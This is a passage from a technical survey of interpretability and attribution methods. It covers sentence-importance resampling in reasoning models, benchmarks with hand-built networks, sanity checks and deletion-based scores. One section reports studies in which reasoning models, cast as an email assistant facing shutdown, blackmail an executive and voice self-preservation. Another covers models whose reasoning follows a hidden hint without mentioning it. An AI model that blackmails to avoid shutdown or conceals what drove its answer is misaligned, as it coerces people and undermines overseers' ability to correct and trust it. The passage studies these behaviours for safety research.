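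*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B. The researchers chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, because no sentence could appear to matter if the model always gave the same answer. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers generated 100 continuations from each point they tested. At that rate, testing every sentence of an average solution takes 14,400 continuations.

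They compared the distribution of final answers when the model kept sentence S with the distribution when it wrote a different sentence T instead:

importance(S) = KL[ p(answer | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

T counts as different from S if a separate network that represents meanings as vectors gives the two sentences a low similarity. Without this filter, a predictable sentence can get a low importance even when the answer depends heavily on it. Suppose the model reaches answer A 80% of the time with S and 20% of the time with a sentence that means something else, but paraphrases S in 90 of 100 attempts. Without the filter, A's probability falls only from 0.80 to 0.74, and the importance is 0.01. With the filter, the importance is 0.83, but the estimate uses only ten continuations.

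On average, sentences in which the model planned or expressed uncertainty, including by reconsidering an earlier step, were more important than sentences in which it recalled facts or did calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, but the leading 6 needs only three. The model's chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell until sentence 13, which raised it sharply. In that sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first.

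An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer. This method missed the importance of sentence 13 because, at that point, the model had a good plan but hadn't carried it out. Overall, the method rated calculations as most important, even when an earlier plan had made them almost inevitable.

Later studies also found that people can't reliably judge a step's importance by reading it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) scores each step by how much it raises the probability of the model's original final answer. Unlike the KL divergence, this score can be negative. In one solution to a geometry problem, two steps looked like routine self-checks, but only one made a large difference, raising the probability by 0.42. The study attributes most of the gains from larger models and extended reasoning to better predictions of the answer before the first step.

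Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the logits of possible answers after each reasoning step. In several families of reasoning models, the answer often settled in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps left its probability unchanged. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. The answer may still functionally depend on the later steps. For example, a step that checks the answer and finds no error leaves its probability unchanged, but could have changed the answer if it had found one.

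### When the removed content returns

A model may drop an idea in one sentence and express it again later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) therefore measures a sentence's resilience, the number of times it must be resampled before its content stops reappearing. The paper also recalculates importance using only the continuations in which the content never reappears.

They applied both measures to a test scenario in which a model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. For each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

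Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling. Continuations without them had almost the same outcomes, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Statements that planned the blackmail mattered more. With the simpler measure from the earlier study, all sentence types had looked about equally important.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements are more like rationalisations than causes of the blackmail, but acknowledge that their evidence about the model's internal motives isn't definitive. The prompt still describes the coming shutdown after a statement is removed, so the model can respond to the threat without restating it.

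The high scores of the planning sentences are harder to interpret because the measure selects continuations by what happens later in them. Suppose a planning sentence has no effect, and half of all continuations end in blackmail with or without it. Every continuation that ends in blackmail will probably state a plan. If the analyst keeps only the continuations without a plan, none of them end in blackmail, and the sentence still gets a score of 0.69. The simpler measure avoids this bias, but it understates the importance of content that the model soon writes again.

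Macar and colleagues also tested sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider. When they inserted handwritten sentences, or sentences from other models or contexts, the rate of blackmail barely changed, and the model often ignored the sentences or soon overrode them. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A small effect from editing a chain of thought may mean only that the model was unlikely to write the inserted text at that point.

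### Total and direct effects

Resampling measures a step's total effect, including everything it changes in the later text. The direct effect is the step's effect when the later text stays fixed. Suppose a model writes "6 × 7 = 42", then "42 + 1 = 43", and answers 43. If the analyst changes the first step to "6 × 7 = 48" but keeps the second, the model can still copy 43 from the second step, so the direct effect on the answer may be zero. If the model rewrites the second step, it will probably answer 49.

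The reverse can happen too. If the analyst deletes "42 + 1 = 43" and asks for the answer immediately, the model may get it wrong, even though it would write the step again if allowed to continue.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting a single reasoning step and leaving the rest intact was an uninformative test of that step's importance, because the model could recover the correct answer from the other steps even when the deleted one was important. The researchers instead removed everything except a chosen set of steps, to find out which sets were enough.

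A fixed chain of thought can still be useful for tracing which sentences depend on which. Bogdan and colleagues prevented all later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence, then measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. They present this as the direct effect, but it also includes some indirect influence, because blocking attention changes the model's internal representations of the sentences in between, even though their words stay the same. Gradient scores such as Jacobian Scopes are also computed with the text fixed.

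Across the 20 solutions, the effects of blocking attention had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the effects of resampling, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. These correlations are too low for one method to substitute for the other, although some disagreement is expected because the two methods measure different things and resampling is noisy. Blocking attention is also an off-distribution intervention.

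*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) makes a related distinction between steps whose underlying computation helps produce the answer and steps the model writes after the earlier text has already determined the answer. It estimates each step's credit from how an intervention changes the model's confidence in its answer.

Part of a prompt can influence a model's answer through its reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions that part. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill Qwen-14B, the model from the mathematics experiments, multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then copied longer and longer portions of them into prompts without the hint. The probability of the hinted answer generally rose gradually as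 they copied more sentences.

This shows that the reasoning alone can lead the model to the wrong answer. It is weaker evidence that the hint influenced every part of the reasoning, since copying more of any chain of thought that ends in B should make B more likely. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often in the hinted reasoning, which is a better sign of the hint's influence.

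Regenerating the text for every prompt sentence takes a lot of computation, so Walker and Ewetz estimate the total effect from direct ones. For each generated sentence, they measure the direct influence of every earlier sentence, set negative values to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1. They then multiply the influences along each path from a prompt sentence to the answer and add up the products. Suppose 0.3 of the direct influence on an answer comes from prompt sentence 1 and 0.7 from a generated sentence. For that generated sentence, 0.1 comes from prompt sentence 1 and 0.9 from prompt sentence 2. Prompt sentence 1 then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and prompt sentence 2 gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, although its direct influence on the answer is zero.

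Following these paths greatly improved coverage of the relevant sentences in the arithmetic problems.

| Model | End-of-sequence tokens, direct only | End-of-sequence tokens, all paths | Fluent substitutes, direct only | Fluent substitutes, all paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.237 | 0.420 | 0.252 | 0.437 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.309 | 0.472 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.191 | 0.442 | 0.196 | 0.458 |
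| Qwen 3 8B | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.250 | 0.436 |

Multiplying influences can suggest a dependence that doesn't exist. If a prompt sentence affects only the wording of a generated step, and the answer depends only on the number in that step, both links are real and their product is positive. But changing the prompt sentence and letting the model write the step again would still give the same answer.

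## Checking the methods against known dependence

Two attribution methods often rank the inputs to the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, but some of it is error. Nobody knows the true dependence of an ordinary trained network on its inputs, so researchers have built networks whose dependence they know in advance.

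### Networks with weights set by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, chose the weights of four small networks by hand. An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, with gates that control how much it writes and keeps. Hao's networks solve three tasks perfectly:

- Counting: decide whether a string of a's and b's contains more a's than b's.
- Pairs: decide whether a string contains an a before a b, a b before a c, a c before a d, or a d before a c, with any letters in between.
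- Brackets: predict which closing bracket must come next.

Two of the networks solve the pairs task. One keeps counters in its memory, and the other is an automaton that moves between a fixed set of states.

Hao tested the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, occlusion, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Occlusion here replaces a symbol with a vector of zeros. LRP passes the output logit back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.

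In the counting network, gradient × input and integrated gradients correctly gave positive scores to a's and negative scores to b's. The plain gradient gave every symbol a score of zero, but only because Hao added two derivatives that cancel. Each symbol is a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for a and (0, 1) for b, and the derivatives with respect to those two numbers are equal and opposite. Their norm would have given every symbol the same non-zero score.

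The string "aacb" contains an a before a b, and either a is enough. In the counter network, occlusion and gradient × input assigned both a's a score of zero. Hao treats this as a failure, but the zeros reflect the same redundancy as in "1 OR 1". Replacing both a's with random letters changes the answer only when both become c, which happens one time in 16.

Occlusion produced a more serious error in the automaton network, where a vector of zeros wipes the memory and the network starts again from the next symbol. When the c in "acb" is occluded, the network answers as if it had read only "b". This changes the answer, so occlusion marks the answer as depending on the c. But "aab", "abb" and "adb" all have the same answer as "acb", so replacing the c with another letter would not change it. The two pairs networks give the same answer as each other for every string, so a test that replaced letters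 with other letters and recorded the answer would give the same results for both.

The plain gradient, gradient × input and LRP attributed the automaton network's answer only to the last symbol. In the bracket network, saturation made all the gradient scores zero. LRP found the matching bracket, while occlusion found it only sometimes.

Hao also tested the methods on 100 random strings that contained at least one of the pairs. He removed the highest-scoring symbol, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until no pair remained. The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better.

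| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and did little better than chance on the other. An analyst usually doesn't know which kind of computation a trained network performs.

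### Varying the saturation

In the counter network, each step changes a counter by v = tanh(u), and Hao varied u to control saturation. The slope of tanh(u·x) at x = 1 is 0.43 when u is 0.6 and 0.0000036 when u is 8. All versions classified strings identically. Gradient × input gave every symbol in "accb" a score of zero at u = 8, while integrated gradients still gave non-zero scores at u = 64.

However, the maps of those scores looked different for u = 8, 16 and 64, even though v differed by less than 0.001. Integrated gradients depend on the function between zero and the actual symbol. No string contains these intermediate values, but the networks differ much more there. At x = 0.05, for example, tanh(8x) is 0.38 and tanh(64x) is 0.997.

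LRP failed for another reason. The counting network's counter returns to zero after equal numbers of a's and b's. Because LRP divides credit in proportion to contributions, it passes no credit back through a zero counter to the earlier symbols. Hao tested this by lowering m in the gate value σ(m), where σ is the sigmoid function. This moved the gates further from 1, so the counter no longer returned exactly to zero. The test used 1,000 strings that each began with at least one balanced stretch.

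| m | Accuracy | Strings whose balanced stretches got no credit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 100% | 99.8% |

The better the network counted, the more often LRP ignored symbols that it had counted.

### Known answers in larger networks

Training a network on data with a planted feature gives more natural weights than setting them by hand. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets this way and found faults in saliency maps, attention weights and models that select part of a text as their rationale. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, hid a few relevant variables with non-linear effects among many columns of noise and found that attribution methods for neural networks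 were still far from reliable.

Such results are hard to interpret because a network may not use the planted feature. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A correct attribution would assign no importance to the central objects, but a benchmark designed on the assumption that the network used them would count this as an error.

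They therefore set the weights of a 17-layer image network by hand so that it detects certain colours, counts the pixels of each, and predicts the most common one. When they tested DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, it found the right pixels but gave some of them positive scores and adjacent ones of nearly the same colour negative scores. The network is a less useful test of the plain gradient, because each colour detector's response peaks exactly at its colour, with a slope of 1 on one side and −1 on the other, so the derivative there depends on a software convention.

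The network also has an optional mode that imitates off-distribution behaviour. In this mode, any unfamiliar colour activates extra channels with random connections to the counters. Blanking a pixel with an unfamiliar grey can then change the output even if the original pixel was irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues use this to argue that judging attributions by blanking pixels is unreliable.

Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compares pairs of models or inputs where a feature should matter more in one than in the other, so the test doesn't require knowing the feature's exact importance. Some methods were more likely than others to overstate the importance of an unimportant feature.

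For transformers, researchers can write a short program and compile it into weights. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes Tracr, which compiles programs written in the language RASP. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists a set of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and a set of 86 programs with compiled transformers meant to be more realistic than Tracr's. Tracr's transformers use hard attention, which selects positions outright instead of weighting them gradually. A tiny change to the input normally leaves the selection the same, so gradient tests should miss any token that only affects which positions are selected.

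Some recent benchmarks use reference answers that are less certain. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares attributions with grammatical links found by an automatic parser, and reports that the attributions' quality differs between model families. But a model may predict the next word from words that the parser doesn't link to it, so a low score could mean either that the attribution is wrong or that the model doesn't follow the grammar.

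*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 100 pairs of texts that differed by a known edit. SHAP scored internal features, which a separate network had extracted from a model's activity, instead of words. It ranked an affected feature above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time when the edit inserted something, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, when the edit removed something. The measured output moved in the expected direction for only 70% of the insertions and 77% of the removals, so some of SHAP's apparent errors may be mistakes in the answers it was checked against.

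### Randomising the weights

An attribution that describes a trained network should change when the weights do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency maps. It also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the training examples, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

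The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several parts of the network. Rankings by absolute score also stayed similar to the original. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the shape of the picture appears in the map whatever the weights are.

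*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images used. If an image contains one object on a blank background, even a random network has little else to respond to, so correct maps for the trained and random networks could look alike. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain and guided backpropagation both passed the check.

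### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, changed the encoding of the input without changing the function. They subtracted 1 from every pixel of some handwritten digits, so the values ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the shift. For a shift m and a unit with weights w and constant b, the new constant is b − w·m. The two networks give the same output for each digit, so a reliable attribution should also stay the same.

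In the three-bit example, this shift turns the observed input (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 0) and the formula into x1 + x3 + 2.

| Method | Bits coded 0 and 1 | Bits coded −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of lowest values | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
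| Marginal replacement | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the gradient methods to their digit networks. The integrated gradients maps differ because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, so they compare the input with different baselines. Kindermans and colleagues also shifted the images by a chequered pattern, which changed the map even with a uniform baseline of the darkest value. Applying the same shift to the baseline prevents this, but gradient × input has no baseline to adjust.

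A method can pass both checks and still be wrong. Suppose a method computes the gradient correctly but then assigns each score to the next position, and the last score to the first. For the three-bit model, this gives (1, 1, 0), which credits x2 and misses x3. The scores still change when the weights do and stay the same when the encoding shifts. Failing a check is more informative than passing it, provided that a correct attribution would have passed.

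### Scores based on deletion

When researchers don't know which inputs a prediction depends on, they usually judge an attribution by removing inputs. A deletion score measures how quickly the output falls as they remove positions one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion score measures how quickly the output rises as they add those positions back to a blank input. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the top-ranked positions, and sufficiency measures how well the output is preserved when only those positions are kept.

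Deletion and insertion scores can rank methods differently. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests models that reason about images. Its proposed method had the best deletion score on a set of visual puzzles, 0.239 against 0.270 for an attention-based method (lower is better). The attention-based method had the better insertion score, 0.622 against 0.617 (higher is better).

A deeper problem is that each score needs a replacement for the removed positions, and the choice of replacement partly determines the ranking. In the three-bit example, deletion ranks x1 and x3 equally with marginal replacement but ranks x3 first with conditional replacement.

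A slight change to the model turns this tie into a contradiction. Suppose the model computes x1 + 0.8·x3. The marginal scores are then 0.5 for x1 and 0.32 for x3, and the conditional scores are 0.1 and 0.32. A method that ranks positions by marginal replacement puts x1 first, while one that uses conditional replacement puts x3 first. The table shows the average squared change in the output when a judge removes each method's top position.

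| Ranking method | Judge uses marginal replacement | Judge uses conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Conditional replacement | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Each method wins when the judge shares its replacement distribution, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ranking is right.

Conditional replacement can also make sufficiency tests misleading. In the original three-bit model, replacing all three bits together changes the output by 1.5 on average. Keeping x2 and drawing the other two bits conditional on its value lowers this to 0.7, even though the model ignores x2, because the drawn x1 then matches the original x1 more often. With marginal replacement, keeping x2 makes no difference. A sufficiency test meant to find which inputs the model uses should therefore draw the replaced inputs independently of the kept ones.

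The same circularity can affect tests of language models. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, replaced the embeddings of top-ranked tokens with zeros and measured the probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the correct next token. On question-answering passages, the scores (lower is better) were 51 for random tokens, 50 for the plain gradient, 34 for gradient × input and 18 for integrated gradients. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both estimate the effect of setting embeddings to zero, which is what the test measures. Their advantage might be smaller if the test replaced tokens with plausible words instead of zeros.

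Rezaee and colleagues adapt sufficiency and comprehensiveness to whole sentences. They keep only the selected sentences in a prompt, or remove them, and use another model to check whether the new response still implies the original one. They note that removal has a limited effect for every method because the model can produce plausible text from memory.

### How much of the input remains

A comparison can also be unfair because it removes more of the input for one method than for another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this fault in two scores that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024 for language models. These scores treat each token's attribution, scaled between 0 and 1, as a probability, rather than removing a fixed number of top-ranked tokens. The sufficiency score keeps each token's embedding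 with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero. The comprehensiveness score removes the embedding with that probability. Both measure how far the next-token distribution moves, relative to an input of all zeros.

A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more words in the sufficiency test. On film reviews with Llama, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores, compared with 18 to 21 with integrated gradients, the plain gradient and the related method DeepLIFT. Random scores also got a better sufficiency result than integrated gradients, 0.132 against 0.089.

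Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.16 average 0.4, and taking their square roots (α = ½) gives 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6. The order of the tokens stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the curve.

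After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but they still did at least as well as several established methods on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness for both models. They acknowledge that its design suits measures of this kind and that it may do worse when only the order of a few top tokens matters.

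The correction makes the amount of removal equal, but the removed embeddings are still zeros, so the inputs remain off-distribution. Tests that remove a fixed share of the tokens, such as those by Liu and colleagues, don't need the correction because their amount of removal is already equal.

### Planting a dependence in one's own model

Benchmarks on other people's networks don't tell an analyst whether a test works on the model at hand. The analyst can check this by adding a dependence to a copy of that model. For a classifier of film reviews, the procedure could run as follows:

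1. Add "Seen on Tuesday" or "Seen on Friday" to several thousand reviews, chosen by a coin flip. Label the Tuesday reviews positive and the Friday reviews negative, whatever they say about the film.
2. Train the copy further on a mixture of these and unaltered reviews, so that it learns the rule without losing its ordinary behaviour.
3. Swap the day in new reviews and confirm that the prediction changes.
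4. Run the attribution test with the same settings as on the original model, and count how often the day ranks first.
5. Add a decoy to the marked reviews. Let "morning" accompany Tuesday and "evening" accompany Friday in 90% of them, and reverse the pairing in the rest. Keep the labels tied to the day, and train a new copy.
6. Swap the decoy alone and confirm that the output stays the same.
7. Run the test again. The day should still receive credit, and the decoy should score no higher than an unrelated word.

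The day and the decoy correspond to x1 and x2 in the three-bit example. The 10% of reviews in which they disagree are necessary because the network could otherwise learn the rule from either word.

Step 6 should compare logits as well as predicted classes. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell images with one cross from images with two. A small box appeared in the bottom left corner for one cross and in the bottom right for two, and the researchers swapped the corners in the validation images. An ordinary network relied on the box and misclassified the validation images. A network trained with everything around the crosses scrambled classified them correctly, yet integrated gradients still highlighted the box. The second network's accuracy shows that the box didn't determine the predicted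 class, but the box could still have shifted the logits. If a decoy shifts the logits, the credit it receives is not an error, and the analyst needs to train the copy further before using it as a test.

For conditional replacement, the sampler also has to learn the planted correlation. A standard BERT model won't have learned to link "Tuesday" with "morning", so the analyst should train it further on the altered reviews. A correctly sampled replacement for the day will then differ from the original only about one time in ten, so the analyst needs 29 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

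If the decoy gets no credit in 30 independent reviews, the true rate of false credit could still be almost 10%. It would take about 300 such reviews to lower that limit to 1%.

A rule based on one word is an easy case, so the analyst should also plant harder cases. The analyst can state the day twice in each review to check whether the test finds redundant words. To check whether it finds words that matter only in combination, the analyst can make the label depend on whether two words match.
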